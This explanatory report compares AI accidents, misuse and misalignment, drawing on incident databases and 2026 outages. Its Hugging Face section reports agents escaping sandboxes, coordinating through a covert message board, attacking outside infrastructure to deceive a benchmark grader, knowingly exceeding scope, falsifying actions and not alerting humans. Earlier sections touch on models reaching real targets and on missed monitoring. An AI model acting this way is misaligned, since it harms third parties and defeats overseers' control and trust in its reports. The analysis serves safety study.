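The developers share the responsibility. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the test logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

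### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had no open connection of this kind when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes without internet access. They could install software packages from an internal service, which downloaded them over its own internet connection. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet. They also used it as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

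OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, which peaked on 11 July. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

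The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). These made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

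Within hours, agents found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they had obtained the flags, so they could have passed by simply submitting them. But the agents had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the grader would also check this, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

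In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. This partly supports an earlier report by Fortune (2026) that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues also found strong evidence that agents often knew they were going beyond the task, whereas Fortune had reported that the models may not have considered their search cheating. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure.

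Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack. A few refused, and one vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws attention to several warnings that OpenAI missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package service caused an outage. Staff blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but the people leading this response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Tests resumed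 on 7 July, and agents were leaving each other messages again the next day. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

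The independent investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. There were too many transcripts for them to read, so they gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them. The agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts had also falsified actions, although all the cases the researchers found were small experiments. The evidence for the main events is stronger, because the researchers could compare the transcripts with the messages, and OpenAI and Hugging Face published their own timelines.

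### Bug or goal?

To distinguish a configuration bug from an unwanted goal, it helps to ask whether the harm would have occurred if the system had been configured correctly, and whether a fixed script with the same permissions would have caused it.

In the first question, "correct" has to mean the configuration that the people in charge intended or believed they had. If it meant a configuration that blocks all harm, the answer would always be no. For the second question, it is more useful to compare the agent with a script that somebody wrote in advance to do the same task than with any possible script, because a script can contain any commands, including harmful ones. In that sense, Amazon is right that any tool could have caused its outage.

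| Case | Harm with the intended configuration? | Harm from a fixed script? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS outage | Probably not, because the engineer's role would have had narrower permissions | Probably not, unless the engineer had written the deletion into the script |
| Wrong advice at Meta | Unclear, because the intended rule for posting is unknown | No, because a script could not have answered a new question |
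| Claude Opus 4.7 | No, because the real company would have been out of reach | Possibly, because a script aimed at the company's web address could have reached the real site |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No, because the public registry would have been out of reach | No, because nobody would have included the registry in the plan |
| Anthropic's research model | No, because the real targets would have been out of reach | No, because it would have stopped or failed when the target did not respond |
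| Muse Spark 1.1 | No, because the other company would have been out of reach | Unclear, because Meta has disclosed little about what the model did |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes, because it happened with isolation that OpenAI had tested and approved | No, because the agents had to find new flaws and coordinate |

The Hugging Face attack is the only case where harm occurred even though the isolation was set up broadly as intended. In OpenAI's tests, the agents were supposed to be separate, but OpenAI relied on a package service that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. This mismatch resembles the interaction failures in Uber's test car.

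In most of the cases, a fixed script would have done no harm, so the agent's choices contributed. That alone does not show misalignment, because a script makes no decisions and so avoids mistaken ones too. Kiro may have made a poor decision about how to carry out a legitimate request, and Mythos 5 acted on a false belief that Anthropic's prompt had encouraged. The agent's response to good evidence that it was going too far also helps distinguish a mistake from an unwanted aim.

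Even the Hugging Face attack can reasonably be called a configuration accident. People had told the agents to attack software, given many of them impossible tasks, removed the usual safeguards and let some of them run for days. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT. Similarly, Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote an essay about the attack for Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested in a comment that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do so. Calling the attack a configuration accident also directs attention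 to something engineers can check, because it is much easier to verify that a connection is closed than to verify a model's aims.

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents that took part, about seven would still have attacked. The number could have been lower, since many agents joined only because others had already made progress, or higher, since a single agent that found a way in could have shared it with the rest.

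Part of the case for misalignment is that agents behaved differently under the same configuration. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked, while some others with similar access read the message board and refused to join in. Configuration cannot fully explain that difference. Anthropic's three models also responded differently to evidence that their targets were real, but they faced different exercises, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

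OpenAI wanted its agents to find and use a particular weakness, but many of them instead tried to satisfy the grader by any available means, while acknowledging that this was outside the task. That is misalignment under the working definition, which requires neither malice nor a secret plan. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, which is difficult to explain as overeagerness to complete a task. OpenAI describes the behaviour as misaligned and found that agents had begun to take on goals from one another.

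The agents increasingly communicated without authorisation and tried to probe the surrounding systems during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI says training reinforced the probing, a form of reward hacking. Repairing the package service in July delayed the agents only briefly, because they found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

The evidence supports different labels for these cases. No public information suggests that the AI agents involved in the AWS outage or the wrong advice at Meta had an unwanted aim. The incidents in Irregular's environments were configuration accidents in the sense that the harm would not have happened without the bug, though Opus 4.7's decision to continue is also a reason to worry about the model. The Hugging Face attack involved misalignment, which did harm because the isolation and monitoring were inadequate. It was also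 an accident, since nobody at OpenAI intended it.

It is unclear how far the attack itself began with a bug, such as a grader that mistakenly rewarded cheating during training. The independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants such investigations to cover both, and The Decoder reports that METR expects a full one to take weeks or months.

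## Accidents and misuse compared: frequency, severity and predictability

The attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented because several organisations investigated it. For most harm involving AI, the only public record is a news story, so comparisons of accidents and misuse usually start from collections of these stories. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that merges reports of the same event into one entry, called an incident. It includes near misses as well as actual harm.

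### CSET's sample of 200 incidents

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, classified a random sample of 200 incidents from this database for CSET. She distinguished six mechanisms, three of them intentional:

- Harm by design, in which the developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people.
- AI misuse, in which a user turns a system to harm against the developer's wishes. In 2023, for example, users of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to say hateful things.
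- Attacks on AI systems, in which somebody makes a system misbehave, often by writing a prompt that gets round its safeguards.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, in which a system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased output.
- Failures of human oversight, in which a person does not catch the system's mistake. A testing organisation used voice recognition to detect cheating in an English test for British visas. The software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings, and reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid.
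- Integration harm, in which a working system does damage because it suits its setting badly. Starbucks used an algorithm to match shifts to expected customers, and its staff got unpredictable hours and incomes.

AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, involved in 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 incidents, the harm was deliberate, but Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. This distinction matters for deciding whom to regulate, but not for the comparison with accidents, because a person intended the harm either way. The counts overlap because one incident can involve several mechanisms, but Hoffmann concludes that most of the incidents were unintentional.

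Hoffmann's 89 failures were not all software bugs. One of her examples is COMPAS, a program that estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend. It wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones, but an investigator might find no faulty code behind that. The failure of an Arkansas program that allocated home care to disabled people was closer to an ordinary bug. The program mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and so miscalculated the care hours of more than 19 per cent of the people in the scheme. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look. Hoffmann does not say how many of the 89 failures were bugs like this, and news reports would seldom reveal it.

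Two features of the study affect its balance of accidents and misuse, probably in opposite directions, but nobody has measured either effect. When intent was unclear, Hoffmann assumed that there was none, so some reckless decisions count as unintentional. She also warns that the database depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories and topics already under debate, so it may contain too much misuse of generative AI compared with less striking harms, such as a bad shift schedule.

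### Whether the balance has moved

The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker in which a language model labels every incident in the database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it now covers 1,600 incidents. Three sets of its labels show how the totals have changed:

| Incidents labelled | Intentional | Malicious actors | Failures and limitations of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
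| 988 | 42% | 29% | 26% |
| About 1,200 | 51% | 35% | 22% |
| 1,600 | About half | Largest group | Second-largest group |

The first row uses counts from the AI Incident Database website. The second uses the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, whose percentages imply a total of about 1,200, and the third uses the Initiative's current page. "Intentional" is broader than misuse because it covers any harm that was an expected result of pursuing a goal. For example, harm from a company rigging its search results to favour its own products could count as intentional.

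Part of the increase between the first two rows may come from changes to how older incidents were labelled. The database grew by about 230 incidents, while the number labelled intentional grew by about 200. Either nearly nine in ten of the new incidents were intentional, or some older labels also changed, which is plausible because the tracker's developers have kept adjusting it.

The yearly figures give better evidence of a shift. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to lack of capability or robustness fell. In the older overview, malicious actors accounted for 57 per cent of the incidents from 2025. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that the number of such incidents had grown eightfold since 2022. But the falling share of failures does not show that systems fail less often, since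 the total number of incidents has also grown. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that part of this growth reflects closer media attention.

Nearly all of the new misuse falls into a few categories. In the older overview, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Since 2023, according to Booth, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. This kind of misuse became common because the technology improved, and people can now make convincing fake videos with an app instead of needing skill.

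*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. Three groups that are mostly deliberate (scams, political influence and sexual images) contain 64 incidents. Two that are mostly accidental (errors in legal and other formal records, and incidents involving robots, vehicles and similar machines) contain 37. The remaining 47 are mixed.

As Atherton warns, these numbers don't show how often each kind of incident happens. Of the 25 incidents in the political group, 14 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake videos there and then searched the local press for earlier ones. A similar search for miscalculated welfare payments could have raised the share of accidents in the batch.

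### What incident counts leave out

A single incident entry can cover one victim or millions. In one of Atherton's new entries, scammers cloned a woman's voice to defraud her mother. In another, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. A third concerns Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated a February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. One case of misuse can also include many harms. By one estimate that Booth cites, Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the height of a scandal that began in December 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether repeats of the same failure should count once or many times.

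Accidents may also be harder to notice than misuse. Someone who loses money to a fake video eventually notices the loss, while someone whose care a program cuts by mistake may assume the decision was correct. Most bugs in training never appear in the database, since only about 2 per cent of its incidents happened before deployment. But victims of fraud may be too embarrassed to report it, and spies and hackers try not to be discovered, so it is hard to say which kind of harm is more underreported.

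The OECD's monitor, which searches the news automatically, lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times as many as the tracker. Part of the gap exists because the monitor includes hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many harms go unreported.

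Studies also define misuse differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, classifies them by whether somebody used the system for its evident purpose. Any use at odds with that purpose is misuse, while harm from errors, bias or poor design is classed under use for that purpose. This avoids guessing at anyone's intent, but a careless manager who uses a system for the wrong job could count as a misuser without wanting to harm anyone.

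Comparisons of severity are weaker still. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that malicious actors account for a growing share of the incidents with moderate or severe harm of several types. But the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot in which two experts separately rated the severity of 10 incidents, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. The tracker's model did about as well. If experts agree this little on how severe an incident was, a trend in the severity labels is weak evidence.

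Another count, sometimes confused with these, covers risks that writers have described. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 documents, which presented 34 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional and left the rest unclear. According to MIT Sloan, the figures in an earlier version were 35 and 37 per cent. The even split does not measure how often either kind of harm happens, but it does show that the literature as a whole pays attention to both, even though individual papers often neglect one.

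### A rare trigger, met by chance or on purpose

Even perfect counts of accidents and attacks would describe only the past. A simple model helps explain how both change as more people use a system.

Suppose a latent bug does harm only under a particular condition, and let q be the fraction of uses that meet it. A single use avoids the bug with probability 1 − q. If the uses are independent, N of them all avoid it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, so the bug strikes at least once with probability

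1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is one in a million, the result depends heavily on how popular the system is:

| Uses per day | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1% | About 97% |
| 100 million | 100 | Practically certain | Practically certain |

A bug that causes a failure once in a million uses would take 100 days, on average, to cause its first failure in the small service and about 14 minutes in the large one. The large service's developers would probably not have seen the bug in testing. A random test of 10,000 uses has a 1 per cent chance of triggering it, and they would need about 3 million uses to have a 95 per cent chance.

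An attacker who finds the trigger can use it every time, which raises q to nearly 1 for their attempts. One of Atherton's entries describes a trading bot that reportedly transferred $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens after a user sent it instructions in Morse code. Ordinary customers would hardly ever do that by chance, so the bot's record with them would not have revealed the risk.

An attacker trying inputs at random would need a million attempts on average to find a trigger. That equals 100 days of normal traffic on the small service, which should attract attention, but 1 per cent of a day's traffic on the large one. Attackers rarely need to search at random. They can study the code if it is public, and with 100 accidental failures a day on the large service, some customers will notice the bug and talk about it.

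An attacker can also choose when to trigger a bug. Suppose the bug is in a payment agent and usually costs $20 each time it occurs, but could empty an account that holds $5 million. On the large service, accidents would cost about $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. One attacker who used the bug to empty that account would do as much damage as nearly seven years of accidents.

The model treats each use as independent, which makes accidents look more predictable than they are. If 100 independent failures are expected each day, the actual number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130, and an insurer could plan for that. But a bug with the same average rate could depend on something that all users share, such as the date. If the condition that triggers it holds for about 32 seconds a year and affects everyone during that time, the bug still causes about 36,500 failures a year, but they all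 occur in those 32 seconds.

Arnold and Toner (2021) describe a fictional accident of this type in *AI Accidents*. Software that assigns ambulances to hospitals works well until 1 January, when it starts sending patients from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice the odd pattern but do not intervene, because the software's strange decisions have always turned out well before.

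Testing can therefore help forecast independent accidents, but it is much less useful for forecasting the others. If 3 million random tests produce no failure, a developer can be about 95 per cent confident that q is below one in a million for users who behave like the testers. The result does not cover conditions that never arose during the tests, and it is almost no help in predicting attacks, because attackers try to behave unlike the testers. The number of attackers also depends on what they can gain and how well others defend themselves, which can change within months, as the growth in deepfake fraud shows.

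Much misuse involves no bug. A scammer who makes a fake video uses the software much as its developers intended, so removing every bug would not reduce that kind of harm.

### What limits the damage

An attacker can look for the most harmful thing a system can do, but needs skill, time and access, and usually wants to avoid getting caught. Few people want to cause a catastrophe, and most who do lack the skill. People worry that capable AI models could supply it.

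Nobody intends an accident, so nobody can deter one. The harm is usually limited because it isn't aimed at anything. Most wrong outputs affect nothing important, and nobody is hiding the bug from the people who try to fix it. This limit is weaker when many copies of a system share the same flaw. Arnold and Toner list "systems with many instances" among the conditions that make severe accidents more likely, citing a fleet of self-driving cars in which any car could crash because of one mistake in image recognition. They add that hackers prefer widely used systems, so shared flaws make attacks worse too.

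Comparisons of accidents and misuse usually give too little weight to the number of steps a harm requires. Some disasters take one wrong output, such as an order to open a valve or launch a missile. An accident can produce that output as easily as an attacker can, so the worst accident and the worst attack on such a system may do the same harm. Other disasters, such as the production of a biological weapon, require a long series of correct steps, so someone or something has to be aiming at the result. If there were ten steps and a malfunctioning system had a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right, it would complete the series once in 10²⁰ attempts. Even 100 million attempts a day for a century would leave less than a 1 in 20 million chance of success.

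An accident can still lead to a long chain of events if other people carry out the later steps. For example, a false alarm might start a war, in which thousands of competent people would do harm on purpose.

### Which danger is larger

People who worry most about misuse can accept that failures are common and still argue that the worst outcomes require intent. If one person in ten million wanted to kill as many people as possible, a service with a billion users would have about 100 such users. At present most would fail for lack of skill. Better models could supply more of that skill, but they should also make fewer ordinary mistakes, as Shah and colleagues at DeepMind argue. Safeguards are also hard to design, because a user's intent is often not apparent from the request. Hoffmann points out that a rule against writing phishing emails will probably block some innocent emails too.

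Recorded incidents show that people misuse AI as soon as misuse becomes easy, but mostly to steal money or humiliate someone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes very few recent incidents to cyberattacks. That may be changing, since Booth reports that Anthropic revealed in November 2025 that it had intercepted a large attack that used its programming agent. Even a large number of scams, however, is poor evidence about how likely someone is to use AI to engineer an epidemic.

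Arnold and Toner argue that AI accidents are "also an urgent concern", but do not rank them above misuse. Several of their reasons also appear in the theories of engineering accidents: AI will be nearly everywhere, users stop checking a system that is usually right, and competition encourages companies and armies to deploy systems before they are ready. They add that flawed models could stay in use for decades, as programs in the 1960 language COBOL have. Unlike misuse, an accident does not require a malicious person and can happen to anyone who deploys AI.

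In Arnold and Toner's most alarming scenario, an American missile defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for enemy launches and fires interceptors, and Chinese commanders take these for an attack and retaliate. All of the scenarios are fictional, and Arnold and Toner count systems that pursue badly specified goals as accidents, which others would call misalignment. In another scenario, insurgents paint school buses so that an American targeting system identifies them as enemy vehicles, which is an attack by any ordinary definition. The argument that a small error could cause an enormous disaster is strongest for systems that control something dangerous and act faster than people can intervene, and weaker for chatbots.

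Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that a developer with no enemies and no rivals could still cause a catastrophe through carelessness or bad luck. They compare such organisational risks with the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters, and list them beside malicious use, competitive races and rogue AIs. They don't claim that a catastrophe is most likely to happen this way.

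People who rank misalignment as the top risk can argue that it combines the worst features of accidents and misuse. A capable system with an unwanted aim would search for weaknesses and carry out long plans, as an attacker does. The aim could also be present in every copy of a model that millions of people already trust, like a shared bug. Copies of one model might therefore start with the same aim, whereas the few malicious people have to find one another and agree. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 agents worked together within days.

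The incident counts offer this view almost no support. Of the 988 incidents, 261 were in the category for failures and limitations of AI systems, and 253 of those were simple lack of capability or robustness. That leaves eight for everything else in the category, including systems that pursue goals of their own. Supporters would answer that they worry about systems more capable than those in the database. That is fair, but their case then has to rest on theory, experiments and a few recent incidents. The ranking also depends on whether one classifies the effects of a reversed reward as a bug or as misalignment.

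### Surveys and the International AI Safety Report

Expert surveys seldom cover ordinary accidents, so they do not settle how accidents compare with misuse. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. Seventy-three per cent answered "substantial" or "extreme" for AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and 86 per cent did so for the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes. The scenarios also included powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, but not a catastrophe caused by an ordinary software fault.

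In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance a narrower question, which was what scenario would be to blame if AI caused an existential catastrophe. The options included misuse, war and several forms of misaligned AI, and the 75 respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely. Again, they could choose a bug or a failure between modules only under "other". Survey designers may omit such accidents because they think they could not be existential, or only because they think of accidents as misalignment.

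The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control. This is close to the old division into accidents and misuse, with misalignment counted as an accident. Bugs and unwanted aims therefore fall into the same category, so judging which is the greater danger requires a comparison within it.

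Some of these disagreements concern frequency, and better records could resolve them. Hoffmann's sample and the MIT tracker differ partly because they define their categories differently, and both rely on press coverage. Compulsory reporting would help, but Booth notes that the laws in the European Union and California cover only the most serious incidents. Until records improve, the most defensible reading is that unintended harm makes up about half or more of the incidents recorded over the years, and deliberate harm most of the recent ones.

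More records of scams and car crashes would not settle the disagreement about the worst case, because the worst outcomes have not happened and such records would not help estimate how likely they are. Someone can consistently think that accidents are more common and misuse is more dangerous, or the reverse. A more useful test of the claim that misuse is more dangerous would be experiments on whether unskilled people can complete a long and dangerous task with a model's help. The same claim about accidents could be tested with a survey of how many critical systems let AI act without a person's approval.

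## How bugs enable attacks and how defence against attack causes accidents

A vulnerability is a bug that someone can exploit to make a system do what its owners would forbid. Whether it leads to an accident or an attack depends on who finds it and what they want. For two and a half years, a bug in JPMorgan's software let three administrators run reports on members of retirement plans whose records they had no right to see. It affected 451,809 records, which included social security and bank account numbers (Shibu, 2024, *The Largest Bank in the U.S. Recently Disclosed a Massive Security Flaw*). The administrators downloaded twelve reports, one administrator told the bank, and the bank knew of no misuse. A dishonest administrator could have run the same reports and sold the results.

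With AI agents, a vulnerability can cause an accident even if no person has noticed it. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's break-in at a real company was an accident that relied on weaknesses already in the company's systems. If a criminal had told a model to break in, the model could have used the same weaknesses, and the result would have been misuse. The company's engineers would have had to fix the same weaknesses in either case.

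People also use AI tools to find and repair vulnerabilities. The start-up AISLE used one to examine CryptoLib, which protects communications between NASA's spacecraft and the ground. According to the Space.com article *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew*, the tool found a serious flaw and helped to fix it within four days, after human reviewers had missed it for three years. AISLE says that an attacker could have used the flaw to send commands to a spacecraft, but only after gaining local access to the system. The company has an interest in making its tool look good, but the bug is notable because CryptoLib is itself a security measure.

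### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Security software often needs deep access to a computer to monitor other programs, so its bugs can do unusual damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their computers.

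CrowdStrike published a root-cause analysis the following month. Its customers run a program called a sensor, which compares activity on their machines with patterns that may indicate an attack. CrowdStrike sends out new patterns in small content files. In February 2024 it added a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code passed only 20 values to the comparison module.

This bug did no harm for months because the tests and the first patterns of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never had to read one there. The update of 19 July contained a pattern that required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list into memory it should not have accessed, and crashed. Because it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike had a program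 that checked new patterns before release, but it was also written for a sensor that received 21 values, so it approved the file.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many machines kept crashing whenever they restarted, however, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

The need to keep up with attackers helps explain why the damage spread so far. Customers could stay on an older version of the sensor, but CrowdStrike sent the content files to everyone at once so that it could respond quickly to new threats. Cloudflare distributed its bot-detection file every few minutes for the same reason, and 16 months after the CrowdStrike failure, that file spread a fault through Cloudflare's network.

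### Microsoft, 12 November 2026

In November 2026 several large systems, most of them American, failed within a week. The first failure came from a fix that Microsoft had started installing in July on its gateway servers, which stand between users and services such as Outlook and Teams. The fix contained a bug that, under certain loads, made many tasks queue for the same shared resource until the server stopped responding. The queues were worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests missed the bug because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

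The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then, at 1:07 UTC on 12 November (El Cronista 2026, citing Microsoft's final report), an automatic system moved Teams traffic to a gateway that also served Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Such moves, called failovers, are routine, but about 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was offline. When American traffic peaked about 15 hours later, servers began to fail.

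Microsoft's traffic software sent users of the failed servers to healthy ones. Charles Lamanna, the executive who explained the outage, said in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* that this normally makes the service resilient. This time it overloaded the remaining servers and caused them to hit the same bug, an example of tight coupling. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, though El Cronista applies that figure to North America only. Safeguards that should have kept the failure within one part of the gateway did not work because of a separate problem, which Lamanna did not describe.

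Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old. Engineers had to write an update and restart each server twice, and restored servers failed again under the backlog of traffic. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the main disruption lasted just under 24 hours.

Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents as causes of the outage. It has publicly described the July change as a fix, but not specifically as a security fix, so the outage provides little evidence about whether rushing to repair security flaws causes accidents.

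### Air traffic control, 13 November

The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for about four hours. People quickly blamed the agency's new AI tools for air traffic control, as Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* recounts. But FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the following day that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings* (2026).

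The FAA first attributed the nationwide ground stop to excess traffic on its telecommunications network, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Older equipment became unstable when the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. The contractor L3Harris had been replacing a copper connection with fibre at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

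On 1 December Bedford gave Congress a fuller explanation, which FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes. A technician had tried to install a new router in October and given up. On 13 November he tried again, not realising that a fault in the fibre line was stopping the router from configuring itself properly. He "forced it through", and the router flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.

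L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and asked the manufacturer to change its software. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that a misconfigured router had created a "loop of data". He said the equipment was not defective, and a senator asked why this installation had caused such trouble when 68 earlier ones had not, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

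The three accounts could all be partly true, but they differ on who was at fault. Bedford and Duffy describe a contractor's mistake, while L3Harris describes a failure in how other companies' products interacted, and each account suits the organisation that gave it. Bedford called his findings preliminary. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* reports that Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and the FAA's supervision of it. None of the accounts involves AI or a security patch.

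### The NSA and the banks

The case with the best evidence that AI contributed indirectly is an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), which lost the use of an internal network for classified information on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said some systems had not come back up as expected after a patch. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the patch was for flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. AI had helped to find these flaws, and in October the NSA and two other agencies had told organisations to install the fixes immediately or take their systems offline.

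The NSA itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". The two explanations are compatible, since installing patches is maintenance. According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), this was the only one of the outages that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI.

The evidence about the banks is weaker. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions for several hours on 16 November and blamed a software bug. According to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, an FBI official traced the problem to software the bank had released that day. Customers of other banks also complained. But a Chase spokesman quoted in Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* said those banks might have been slow only in transactions with Chase, in which case there was a single outage that affected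 customers elsewhere.

*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), published by Fortune, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked both the NSA outage and the "banking outages" to botched patches for flaws that AI had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats another newspaper's report, which Stanciuc's site had not verified, that three unnamed people said bank executives and the NSA had told Congress something similar. Warner also said he had spoken to experts at JPMorgan and the NSA, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are ...* (2026).

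People with access to the banks therefore think patches caused the outages, and they may well be right. But JPMorgan did not say publicly that its faulty release was a security patch, and companies release software for many other reasons. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* notes that Warner called his assessment preliminary and gave no technical findings.

### Why many people suspected an attack

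After the flights stopped, the Secretary of Homeland Security would not rule out a cyberattack. On 17 November Fortune claimed in a headline that the White House was starting to admit to an attack by rogue AI. A day later Forlini wrote in the same magazine that officials had made clear there was no coordinated cyberattack. Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reports that members of Congress pressed Clayton on whether so many failures could be a coincidence, and that he replied he had no indication they were related.

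It was reasonable to suspect an attack at first, because a common form of attack floods a system with traffic until it stops working, and both Microsoft's gateway and the FAA's network were overloaded. Microsoft's engineers needed about three hours to establish that the overload came from having too few working servers rather than a sudden surge in demand. Cloudflare's engineers had also suspected an attack during their outage a year earlier.

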